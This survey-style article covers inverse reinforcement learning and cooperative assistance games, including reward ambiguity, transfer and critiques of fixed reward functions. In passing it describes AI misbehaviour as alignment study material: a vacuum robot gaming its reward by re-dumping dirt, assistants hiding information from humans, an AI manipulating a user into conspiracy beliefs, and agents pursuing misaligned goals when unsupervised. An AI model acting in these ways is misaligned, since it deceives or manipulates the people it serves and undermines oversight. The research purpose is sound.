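# Learning what people want from their demonstrations, and when it helps that the human teaches

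## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. Someone who builds a machine to serve a person can write the machine's goal into its program or have the machine learn the goal by watching the person. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posed the second option as a formal problem in 1998. Researchers have since used IRL to predict taxi drivers' routes and to teach simulated cars to drive, and some see it as a starting point for aligning much more capable machines with human wishes.

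The worry behind this approach goes back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone building a machine that people cannot effectively interfere with once it runs should first make certain that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pairs this warning with an example from the AI textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. If a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, the robot's best strategy is to clean up some dirt, dump it back on the floor and repeat. This strategy earns a high reward but doesn't keep the floor clean, which is what the designer wanted.

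Writing down a better measure is often hard, even for people who can do the task. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and trades these off against each other. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could state the exact weights, which is much harder than showing someone how to drive.

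### Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process, which models an agent acting in steps. At each step, the world is in some state s (where the robot stands, which floors are dirty). The agent picks an action a, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. These probabilities are called the dynamics of the environment. A reward function R gives each outcome a number that represents how good it is for the person. In the simplest version, this number depends only on the state.

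A policy π is a rule for what the agent does in each state. Its value is the total reward that an agent following it can expect, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(s; π) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], starting from s₀ = s.

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts for 8.1 now. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. An optimal policy always picks an action with the highest Q.

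Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for an optimal policy. Russell posed the inverse problem of determining the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time and in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) reproduces his statement of the problem. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) was the first to address it in machine learning. The paper characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms for choosing among them.

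A machine that infers a reward function, instead of just copying the behaviour, can compute a new policy when the situation changes. Abbeel and Ng point out that traffic is different on every trip, so a trajectory copied from one trip is useless on the next. This promise of transfer is the main attraction of IRL, and the last part of this section is about how far it holds.

When the possible reward functions form a known family, the unknown reward parameter θ specifies which one is the person's. Regret is the reward lost because the robot acts on its estimate of θ instead of the true value. If π* is optimal for the true reward and π̂ is the robot's policy, the regret from state s is V(s; π*) − V(s; π̂), with both values computed under the true reward. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy as aligned to within ε if its regret is at most ε from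 every state. A robot with a badly wrong estimate can still have no regret if the errors don't affect what it does.

### Margins and matched features

Many reward functions usually fit a demonstration, so every IRL algorithm needs a further rule for picking one. Developing a step from Ng and Russell, Abbeel and Ng look for a reward under which the demonstrator does clearly better than the alternatives.

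Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, R(s) = θ·φ(s). In driving, the features φ might record the current lane and the distance to the nearest car, and θ holds the weights. They add up how much of each feature a policy collects over time, with discounting, and call this list of totals the policy's feature expectations, μ(π). The value of the policy is then θ·μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations are equally good whatever θ is.

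The algorithm starts with a list containing one arbitrary policy. It finds the weights, of bounded size, under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy on the list by the widest margin, then adds the optimal policy for those weights to the list and repeats. It stops when no weights within the bound put the demonstrator ahead of every listed policy by more than a small ε. Some random mixture of the listed policies then performs within ε of the demonstrator under the true weights, even though these are unknown. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

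Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm by having one of them drive in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, while the "nasty" style hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm produced a recognisable imitation of each style, and the weights it learned mostly made sense. For example, a collision got a weight of −0.077 in the nice style and +0.234 in the nasty one. But the guarantee covers only performance, and Abbeel and Ng point out that the algorithm need not recover the true reward, since matching the feature expectations is enough. This is fine for a car that stays on the same kind of road, but less satisfactory if the goal is to learn what the driver cares about.

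### Noisy choice and Bayesian updating

Ramachandran and Amir keep all the candidate reward functions and give each a probability. The learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions, and revises it as the demonstrator acts. The prior can include knowledge about the task. If most states matter little, it can favour rewards near zero, and if the task has a few goals, it can favour rewards that are low in almost all states and high in only a handful.

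Revising the belief requires a model of how the demonstrator chooses. A perfect chooser would be a brittle assumption, since a single slip would rule out the true reward for good. The standard replacement is noisily rational choice, also called Boltzmann choice:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β·Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′; θ)),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly choices favour better actions. At β = 0 they are random, and as β goes to infinity they become perfect. In between, the chooser makes mistakes, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

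Suppose a robot wants to know whether a colleague prefers coffee or tea, and thinks both equally likely. If the colleague prefers coffee, making coffee has value 1 and making tea has value 0; if the colleague prefers tea, the values are swapped. Let β = 2. The colleague makes coffee. A coffee lover does this with probability e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88, and a tea lover with probability 1/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.12. By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief that the colleague prefers coffee rises from 0.50 to 0.88. A second coffee multiplies the odds by e² again, to about 55 to 1, and the belief rises to 0.98. If the colleague had made tea the second time, the belief would have returned to 0.50. With β = 0, the belief would have stayed at 0.50 whichever drinks the colleague made.

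Suppose the robot must use such a belief to decide which supplies to order. It can buy coffee alone, worth 1 to a coffee lover and 0 to a tea lover; tea alone, worth 0 to a coffee lover and 1 to a tea lover; or a mixed box, worth 0.9 to either.

| Coffees seen | Belief in coffee | Expected regret, coffee only | Expected regret, mixed box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
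| 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

After one coffee the robot should still buy the mixed box, even though coffee is by far the likelier hypothesis. A robot that simply acted on the most probable reward function would get this wrong. Ramachandran and Amir proved the general rule: a robot minimises its expected regret by following the optimal policy for the mean reward, averaged over its belief. The reason is that, for a fixed policy, value is a linear function of the rewards, so averaging the value over the belief gives the same answer as averaging the rewards first. (The rule is for a robot that has finished learning. One that can still watch or ask may have reason to wait.)

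Real problems have too many candidate rewards to list in a table. Ramachandran and Amir sample from the belief by a random walk through the space of reward functions, updating the optimal policy only when a step changes it. They tested this on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using simulated demonstrators that were good but not optimal. The estimates were closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policies had less regret.

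Their model also assumes that the demonstrator pursues reward rather than exploring, and that the demonstrator's policy does not change over time. People who are still learning a task violate both assumptions. Later sections discuss how a wrong choice model can mislead the reward learner.

### Maximum entropy over whole paths

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return to matching features but want a unique answer. Suppose a driver's trips average six miles of interstate and two left turns. Many different probability distributions over routes have those averages, and most of them also favour some routes for no reason that the data supply. The principle of maximum entropy selects the distribution that matches the averages and is otherwise as uncommitted as possible. When actions have certain outcomes, it has the form

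P(path | θ) = exp(θ·f) / Z(θ),

where f counts the features along the path and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Fitting θ means adjusting the weights until the model's expected feature counts equal the driver's.

This is the noisily rational choice model applied to whole paths, with β absorbed into the size of θ. Modelling whole paths instead of single actions changes the predicted probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. The road forks at A; one branch is the third route, and the other forks again into the first and second. A model of action-by-action choice splits the probability evenly at each fork, so the third route gets 50% and the others get 25% each. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third. The action-level model can therefore give a route a higher probability merely because it has fewer forks, and a learner that fits such a model may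 mistake the effect of the road layout for a preference.

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and tested the models on 7,403 trips they had held back. They counted how often a model's predicted route shared at least 90% of its distance with the real one. The maximum entropy model's predictions met this threshold for 53% of trips, compared with 50% for the action-level model, 47% for a margin-based planner, and 43% for a rule that always predicted the fastest route. The gain over the action-level model is statistically significant but small. The test also measures how well the models predict routes, which is weaker evidence about why the drivers chose the routes they did.

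### What perfect behaviour leaves open

A demonstrator's behaviour does not determine the reward function, even if the demonstrator never makes a mistake and the learner watches forever and knows the dynamics exactly.

A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Brown and colleagues describe the full set of reward functions that fit a given policy. When the reward is linear in features, this set is a region bounded by flat faces, and it always includes the zero reward. Other rewards on the boundary are nearly as unhelpful, because they make the demonstrated policy optimal along with policies the person would hate. A reward function can therefore fit the behaviour perfectly and still be a bad one to give a robot. For alignment, Brown and colleagues require every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward to be optimal under the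 human's as well.

Mistakes help the learner here. If it knows that the demonstrator is noisily rational with β = 2, then under the zero reward each choice is a coin flip, and ten coffees in a row have a probability of about 0.001, compared with 0.28 under the coffee hypothesis. The frequency of mistakes also reveals how much better one action is than another, which a perfect chooser's behaviour never shows. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves exact versions of this, showing that a noisily rational policy leaves a strictly smaller set of candidate rewards than an optimal one does. However, the extra information depends on the formula for noisy choice being right. The formula also contains only the product of β and Q, so a learner that does not know β cannot distinguish a careful person with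 mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences.

A second ambiguity survives the noise. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping. It rewards the agent for entering a state with high Φ and penalises it for leaving. Along any path the terms cancel in pairs, and in the long run only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on the starting state and not on what the agent does. All policies therefore gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, along with a converse: apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, no other change is guaranteed to preserve optimal behaviour unless one knows more about the environment. For example, if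 the vacuum robot gets a point for each cleaning and no penalty for dumping, it can collect points forever by dumping dirt and cleaning it up again. A penalty of one point for each dumping removes this exploit, because the loop then yields no net reward (leaving discounting aside).

The third ambiguity comes from the demonstrator's efficiency. A competent demonstrator goes where the reward is and stays away from everything else. In Abbeel and Ng's simulator, the nice driver spent none of the two minutes off the road on the left. This suggests that leaving the road there was not worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether doing so would have been slightly annoying or catastrophic. Skalse and colleagues proved that the trajectories of an optimal policy leave the reward in unvisited states almost unconstrained, except that it must not make a detour into those states attractive. A noisily rational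 demonstrator eventually visits every reachable state, but this can take a long time. With β = 2 and two actions whose values differ by 5, the demonstrator chooses the worse one about once in 22,000 choices.

### Moving the robot to a new setting

Much of this ambiguity is harmless as long as the robot stays in the environment where it learned. Skalse and colleagues compared the ambiguity each kind of data leaves in the reward with the ambiguity each use of the reward can tolerate. In a fixed environment, most data sources, including noisily rational behaviour, determine the reward well enough to compute an optimal policy. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the environment changes, which is the case people wanted a reward function for.

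An office worker presses the lift button in the lobby, rides to the first floor and walks to a desk. The true reward is 10 for reaching the desk. A shaped alternative also adds 5 for pressing the button in the lobby and subtracts 5 for walking away from the first-floor landing. The total is 10 under both rewards, so the worker's behaviour fits either one. Suppose a robot learns the shaped reward and is then put in a building with a broken lift, where pressing the button leaves it in the lobby. It earns 5 points per press and never takes the stairs. This is the same problem the vacuum robot had, except that the robot learned the faulty reward from flawless behaviour instead of getting it from a designer.

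The harm in this example comes from attaching the 5 points to a state and an action. If the learner had attached them to arriving on the landing, pressing the broken button would earn nothing. Shaping of that form preserves optimal behaviour under any dynamics, provided the discount factor stays the same. But rewards that depend on the next state are ambiguous in another way. Suppose a ferry lands on the north or south bank with equal probability, and a passenger values either landing at 1. A rival reward of 2 for north and 0 for south has the same average, so it predicts the same choices. If the ferry later lands only in the south, a robot with the rival reward gains nothing by boarding and will prefer any alternative worth more than 0.

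Skalse and colleagues turned this into a theorem. For any true reward function and any choice of numbers, some rival reward is indistinguishable from the true one in the training environment, yet has exactly those numbers as its expected rewards in the new environment, for every state and action where the dynamics differ. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a longer treatment, restates the result and describes the learned reward as "essentially unconstrained" in deployment. This is a worst-case result, which shows only that such rivals exist. A sensible prior may make them improbable, but that improbability would come from the prior and not from the data.

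According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), none of the standard models of behaviour can guarantee transfer to new dynamics or a new discount factor, even when the model is exactly right. Transfer to a new discount factor can fail because the shaping terms cancel only at the discount factor γ for which they were built. A new starting state is safe if the learner knows the demonstrator's policy in every state. But a learner that has only seen trajectories from one starting point may reach states the demonstrator never visited, where it knows almost nothing about the reward.

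Watching the same person in more than one environment can reduce the ambiguity. A reward that fits the worker's behaviour in the building with the lift will often fail to fit it in the building without one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that, for noisily rational behaviour, observations under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) studied an agent that acts for a human in one task after another, receives a demonstration whenever its choice surprises the human, and aims to keep the number of surprises small.

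In the most recent work, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) give a method for choosing which environments to collect demonstrations in. Changing the environment is often easy (a robotics lab can vary the weight or friction of an object), while each demonstration takes a skilled person's time. For every environment, they measure how much the demonstrator's policy would shift if the reward changed in a given direction. If it would not shift at all, no number of demonstrations in that environment helps to determine the reward in that direction. Their method first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then requests each new demonstration in the environment where it should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. It learned an equally transferable reward from as few as a fifth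 of the demonstrations that the comparison methods needed. Their main guarantee assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the learner knows β; a wrong β adds an error in proportion to how suboptimal the demonstrator is. The learner chooses every environment, and the demonstrator performs the task there without trying to be informative.

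## The alignment problem as a game in which only the human knows the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the demonstrator performs the task as though nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that a plan for alignment should not start from this assumption. They found two flaws in running IRL on a person and having the robot act on the reward it infers.

The flaw that is easy to fix is that the robot may treat the person's reward as its own. People's behaviour in the morning often shows a desire for coffee, and a robot can learn this by IRL. If it adopts the learned function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell described such a robot washing its own face and then trying to drink coffee, when the person would have liked it to make the coffee while they washed. *AssistanceZero* (2025) similarly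 criticises code-completion tools such as Copilot for predicting the user's next action, when a good assistant would complement it. The flaw can be fixed by giving the robot one permanent objective, the human's reward, and letting it learn what that reward is. The robot is then rewarded when the person has coffee, rather than when it has coffee itself.

The harder flaw is the assumption that the human acts efficiently. Making coffee efficiently while a robot passively watches is a poor way to teach it the task. A helpful person would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is, and say what to do if the pot has stood too long on the hot plate. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol is for, or make a bad cup and let the person correct it. An algorithm that assumes efficient coffee-making cannot account for any of this, and it cannot learn goals from language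 either. As Hadfield-Menell put it, people cannot describe their goals to an IRL system in words, because it would only learn how they would like it to talk.

### The parts of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the human and the robot two players in one game. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and later papers mostly call it an assistance game. (Hadfield-Menell himself uses "assistance game" for a wider class, with CIRL as the simplest case.) It is a Markov decision process with a second player and one hidden quantity:

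M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩.

An office kitchen can illustrate the parts.

| Part | Meaning | In the kitchen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S | The possible states of the world | What is on the counter and in the cupboards |
| Aᴴ | The human's actions | Grind beans, fetch a teabag, say something |
| Aᴿ | The robot's actions | Fill the kettle, order supplies, ask a question, wait |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | The water boils if either player fills the kettle and switches it on |
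| Θ | The set of possible reward parameters θ, of which only the human observes the true one | "Prefers coffee" and "prefers tea" |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | The reward, which both players share | 1 when the human gets the drink they prefer |
| P₀ | The prior over starting states and θ, which both players know | A stocked kitchen, with coffee and tea equally likely |
| γ | The discount factor | How much tomorrow's drink counts today |

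The human's policy πᴴ can depend on θ and on everything that has happened so far. The robot's policy πᴿ can depend only on what has happened. The two policies together have the value

V(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ],

where the average runs over the starting state, the value of θ and any chance events. An optimal policy pair has the highest such value. It is the best that the two players could do if they agreed on a plan before the human found out θ. Because the average includes every possible θ, the plan has to work for tea drinkers as well as coffee drinkers.

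### One round of play

Before the first step, a starting state and a value of θ are drawn at random from the prior. Suppose θ is "prefers coffee". The human observes this, while the robot knows only that coffee and tea were equally likely.

Both players then look at the kitchen and choose their actions. In the original definition they choose at the same time, although the game can represent turn-taking by ignoring one player's action at every other step. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) lets the human move first at each step, so the robot can respond to what it has just seen. Say the human grinds beans and the robot fills the kettle. Both players are credited with the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), each sees what the other did, and the next state is drawn at random. The process then repeats.

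The robot earns the reward but doesn't see it, because its policy takes only states and actions as inputs. If it could see the reward, making a single cup of coffee would reveal θ. But it can't, so once θ is drawn, everything the robot learns about it comes from the human's behaviour.

What the robot learns from an action depends on what the human would have done under the other values of θ. If coffee drinkers and tea drinkers both begin by taking a mug, the robot learns nothing from that action about which drink the human wants. If coffee drinkers always begin with the grinder and only tea drinkers begin with a mug, the robot can conclude from the same action that the human wants tea. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe it as a distinctive feature of assistance games that the robot's next belief depends on the human's entire policy, including the actions the human did not take.

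### Why the human teaches and the robot learns

Teaching and learning arise because the players share a payoff and one of them lacks information that would raise it, even though the reward function has no term for either.

In the earlier example about ordering supplies, a robot that knew nothing of the human's taste did best to buy the mixed box, worth 0.9, when the preferred drink alone was worth 1. If the robot places twenty orders, without discounting, and the human says nothing, the total is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the human first states their preference, which takes time worth 0.5, the total is 20 × 1 − 0.5 = 19.5, so the human should speak. If the human has not spoken and a question would take the same amount of their time, the robot should ask, because the human's lost time lowers the robot's score too.

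With a single order, however, speaking gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and silence gives 0.9, so the robot should buy the mixed box without asking. In an assistance game, the players exchange information only to the extent that it increases their reward, whereas the older theory of optimal teaching treats efficient learning as the objective. Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a robot that can only take steps in designing a computer chip. It has no reason to ask about the rest of its user's life, and nobody has to program this restriction, because it follows from what the robot can do.

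Woodward and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks on an assistance game, and the networks learned to share and seek information and to ask and answer questions, as described in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024). The incentive to inform can lead the human to perform the task less well, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that expert demonstrations are in general not the human's best choice.

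### Four neighbouring models

IRL is the special case of the game in which the human's policy is fixed in advance. If the human always gives expert demonstrations, the robot's best response is to infer θ from them and act on the result. Different IRL algorithms assume different fixed policies, but they don't account for the possibility that a human who knows how the robot learns might want to change policy.

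Economists study a similar situation, the principal–agent problem, in which an employer (the principal) sets incentives so that an employee (the agent) will raise the employer's profit. The employee knows things that the employer does not and has different desires, so their interests conflict. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an artificial agent need not have such desires. If people could write down the correct reward function, they could program it in and the problem would disappear. In their model, misalignment comes only from the robot's ignorance of the reward. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses the economists' terms to describe what happens when a designer gives a machine incomplete or incorrect incentives, but models the solution as a cooperative game.

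*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) had already described an assistant that does not know its user's goal. The user picks one of a finite set of goals, such as opening a certain folder or cooking a certain dish. The assistant sees the state of the world and the user's actions, and tries to maximise a reward that both share. This would be an assistance game, with θ standing for the goal, except that the model also fixes the user's policy, meaning the probability of each action given the state and the goal. This makes the user part of the environment, so only the assistant has decisions to make.

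Treating the user this way lets a designer estimate the policy from the behaviour of real users, because the policy "need not be optimal in any sense". But the user in this model cannot start behaving differently because the assistant is learning. The user will linger over a folder as a hint, for example, only if the designer has put lingering into the policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to study the incentive to teach, which requires a model where the human chooses how to act.

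Another related approach is to learn the reward first and act on it afterwards. The computer scientist Rohin Shah explained how this differs from assistance on the podcast TalkRL, while discussing his 2020 paper *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. In his example, a robot has to bake Alice an apple, blueberry or cherry pie, but it does not know which she wants and cannot reach her at the office. A system that must finish learning before it acts can either guess the filling or wait for her to come home. An assistant can make the crust, which is the same for all three pies, and ask Alice about the filling when she arrives. This plan relies on information that the robot does not have yet but expects to get.

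Shah describes two further benefits of combining learning with acting. First, an assistant can ask only questions that affect its plans. A robot whose only task is to learn θ might ask Alice where she would hide if Martians landed, since the answer is part of her reward function, but an assistant would wait to ask until a landing looked likely. Second, an assistant can learn during the task. If it sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl without first watching her bake a whole pie.

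Learning first and acting later is a special case of the assistance game in which all the communication happens in an opening phase. Alternating ten steps of learning with ten steps of acting does not restore the benefits lost by separating the two if the learning component still has no access to the plans. Shah's comparison of optimal agents shows that the best assistant is better than the best two-stage system, but it leaves open whether anyone can build something close to either.

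### What the definition takes for granted

The definition assumes that θ is fixed and that the human knows it. It also assumes that both players start from the same prior, that both see the state and each other's actions, and that the robot's only aim is to maximize the human's reward.

People often do not know what they like until they have tried it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) replaces the human who knows the reward with one who is still learning it. Lawrence Chan, the paper's first author, wrote in *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later* that it is "very weird" to assume that people know their reward function and can act optimally on it.

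The common prior matters because a human who wants to inform the robot must be able to predict what the robot will conclude. It also limits what the robot can learn. Suppose the robot initially gives coffee a probability of 1%. With the noisily rational model from before and β = 2, each coffee the human makes multiplies the odds by about 7.4, so three coffees raise the probability to 80%. A prior that is too low but above zero therefore does little lasting harm. But if the human's favourite drink is cocoa and Θ contains only coffee and tea, the robot can never learn this, however much evidence it sees.

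Hadfield-Menell attributes many failures of real systems to missing features of this kind. His example is Facebook, which could measure how much people engaged with the site but not how much they regretted it. In his thesis, he showed that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about can keep making mistakes with positive probability forever. He suggests fitting the prior to data when a product has many users, and making it as broad as possible when the aim is to analyse worst cases. He also says that much of the work on assistance games lacks a more rigorous account of where the prior should come from.

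The definition of an assistance game assumes that the robot has the right aim, and this assumption separates the game from the principal–agent problem. In his retrospective, Chan recalls that researchers at the time had little understanding of how reinforcement learning could produce a system that optimises something other than the reward it was trained on. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, cites findings by Lynch and colleagues (2025) that frontier models acting as agents pursued misaligned objectives far more often than evaluations under supervision had suggested. An assistance game describes what a robot with the right aim should do, but gives no method for instilling that aim. Hadfield-Menell calls assistance games primarily an analytical tool, and told AXRP that merely designing a current system as the solution to one would not meaningfully reduce existential risk.

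### When the players cannot see everything

In the basic game, the only hidden information is θ, which the human knows and the assistant does not. Real assistants often have information that their users lack, such as the contents of a file the assistant has just opened. Emmons and colleagues studied assistance games in which each player sees only part of the world, and asked whether an assistant that fully shares the human's goal would ever hide information from the human.

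They say an action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the human a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first by scrambling or discarding parts of it, but could not produce the first from the second that way. They found three reasons for a well-meaning assistant to interfere.

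An assistant may have to hide one fact to convey another. Suppose a robot knows that a pan has a loose handle and can signal to the cook only by switching off the oven's temperature display. If both understand a dark display to mean "don't lift the pan", the cook can no longer read the temperature but may avoid a burn. Emmons and colleagues proved that in some games an assistant with private information must take such actions to play optimally, even when the human also plays optimally and an otherwise equivalent action would have hidden nothing. There is still always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy, taken as a whole, does not interfere with what the human observes, so the finding is consistent with the classic result that free information never hurts a decision-maker. A cook who knows the convention also keeps accurate, though less certain, beliefs, which is why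 Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception.

An assistant can also hide a fact to learn what a person prefers. Someone who sees that the tea is stale will take coffee whatever their taste. If the assistant hides the staleness, the choice reveals their preference, though they may end up with stale tea. This reason for hiding facts applies when the human considers only the immediate result of each choice. It goes away if the human plays optimally or can tell the assistant what they want.

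The last reason is human error. Suppose coffee is better than tea by 1 with ordinary beans and by 5 with good beans, each equally likely, and the human chooses noisily with β = 2. If the human can see which beans there are, they wrongly pick tea 12% of the time with ordinary beans and almost never with good beans, or about 6% overall. If they can't see the beans, they act on the average difference of 3 and pick tea about 0.25% of the time. Coffee is the right choice either way, so knowing about the beans only adds mistakes, and an assistant that believes this model of the human has a reason to hide the label. That conclusion is worrying because the formula behind it is only a convenient approximation of how people choose.

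The robot may also see less of the world than the human does. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study repeated games in which the human observes a hidden state of the world and the assistant sees only the human's actions. They give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for this setting. They measure success by how far the total reward falls short of what the best joint policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned.

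### Is there a fixed reward function to find?

The most basic objection is that θ does not exist. Assistance games assume that the human has a reward function, though the robot doesn't know which one. Spizzirri explicitly criticizes these games and calls the assumption of a utility function "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice".

Spizzirri argues, in part, that facts about behaviour do not settle what ought to happen. Someone may choose an option out of deep conviction, whim, social pressure or misunderstanding, and the choice looks the same in each case. Defenders of reward learning can accept this, because they already know that behaviour fits many reward functions and they add assumptions to choose among them. The argument is stronger against the assumption that some reward function must be the right one.

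Here Spizzirri relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A reward function, however, makes any two outcomes comparable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. They may prefer neither option to the other. A reward function can represent this only as a tie, which implies that a small pay rise in one country would settle the choice. If the person would still have no preference after the pay rise, the options were never tied, and no single number for each can describe the person's attitude. The paper cites experiments from 2019 and 2023 in which people did have such gaps in their preferences, so the objection does not depend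 on accepting Berlin's philosophy.

They add that people construct their preferences from reasons and from concepts such as honesty or health. A number can record how much a person prefers something but not why, so a robot that has learned only the number may extend it to new cases in ways the person would not endorse. A reward that depends only on the current state and action also cannot easily represent commitments over time. Whether an action keeps a promise depends on what someone said earlier, so the designer has to include that history in the state.

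Preferences also change. A robot that assumes θ is fixed will treat a change of taste as conflicting evidence about a single, constant taste. In the earlier example with β = 2, someone who makes coffee ten times and then switches permanently to tea has to make tea ten times before the robot's belief returns to 50%.

The problem becomes worse when the machine can cause the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this case by letting θ change from step to step, partly in response to what the AI does. Russell and Anca Dragan, who helped write the 2016 definition, also worked on this paper. In its example, an AI can turn Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories by showing them to him. Bob now wants never to see them, but as a believer he would always want to. If each step is scored by the reward function Bob has at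 that moment, the first exposure counts −100 and each later one +100, so over any period longer than two steps the best policy is to convert him. If his initial reward function scores every step, the AI leaves him alone, but if he had started out as a believer, it would show him conspiracy theories forever.

Letting the robot track Bob's changing θ does not help, because the designer must still choose which θ to use when judging the outcome. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to choose. Each either rewarded influence that people would object to or was so restrictive that the AI could not act in many settings. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) draws the related conclusion that a measure of satisfied preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they come to want.

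One defence of assistance games, from Hadfield-Menell, is that the assumption is "wrong but perhaps useful", and that θ can be read in two ways. If θ stands for a person's welfare, in the moral philosopher's sense, it is reasonable to treat it as fixed, but the person may not know it, and its connection to their behaviour may be very complicated. If θ stands for what the person feels like doing from day to day, their behaviour is a decent guide to it, but it is not fixed. Each reading keeps one premise and gives up another, so this reply defends particular uses of the model more than the definition as a whole.

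Another reply is to use something richer than a single number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest rewards with several components, or ranges of values instead of exact ones, which leave some pairs of options unranked. Spizzirri answers that this only postpones the problem, since the machine must eventually do one thing. It must then weigh the values, pick arbitrarily, or ask. Assistance games already let the machine ask, so the defender can accept that option. But Spizzirri doubts that people could answer at the scale on which such systems act, and someone with a real gap in their preferences may have no answer.

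On Spizzirri's account, a specification becomes a trap when the process it governs stops revising it. A defender can reply that the assistant keeps updating its belief. This only partly answers the objection, because the assistant updates its belief only within Θ, which the designer fixed. Spizzirri argues that concepts such as consent change their meaning once people live with AI systems, and no update within Θ would capture that. The assistant would need a way to add possibilities that its designers had not thought of. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that he had been thinking about mechanisms for this, but the 2016 definition contains none.

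The critics leave room for limited tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning where people are willing to trade their values off against each other, and Spizzirri considers a fixed specification often adequate for bounded tools that people monitor. For an assistant involved in someone's whole life, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would change the target to the standards of a good assistant. Their objection is therefore strong against trying to learn everything a person values, but weak against using θ for a particular job. The early examples of assistance games were limited in this way, and θ was usually a short list of numbers.

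## Why an expert performance is not the best lesson

A person who will benefit from a robot's later work has a reason to demonstrate a task differently from how an expert would perform it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a simple kind of assistance game in which the robot watches the human act and then works alone. They proved that in some of these games, when the robot expects an expert demonstration, the human can increase the reward for both players by giving a different one.

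Suppose the robot interprets the human's actions as an expert's and must then act on what it has learned. The human knows θ, shares the reward from the robot's later work, and can predict what the robot will conclude from each action. If an action is slightly worse as a performance but gives the robot a more useful belief, the human should take it whenever the robot's later gain is larger than the human's immediate loss. The set-up of the game guarantees everything in this argument except that such an action exists, so the proof needs only one example where it does.

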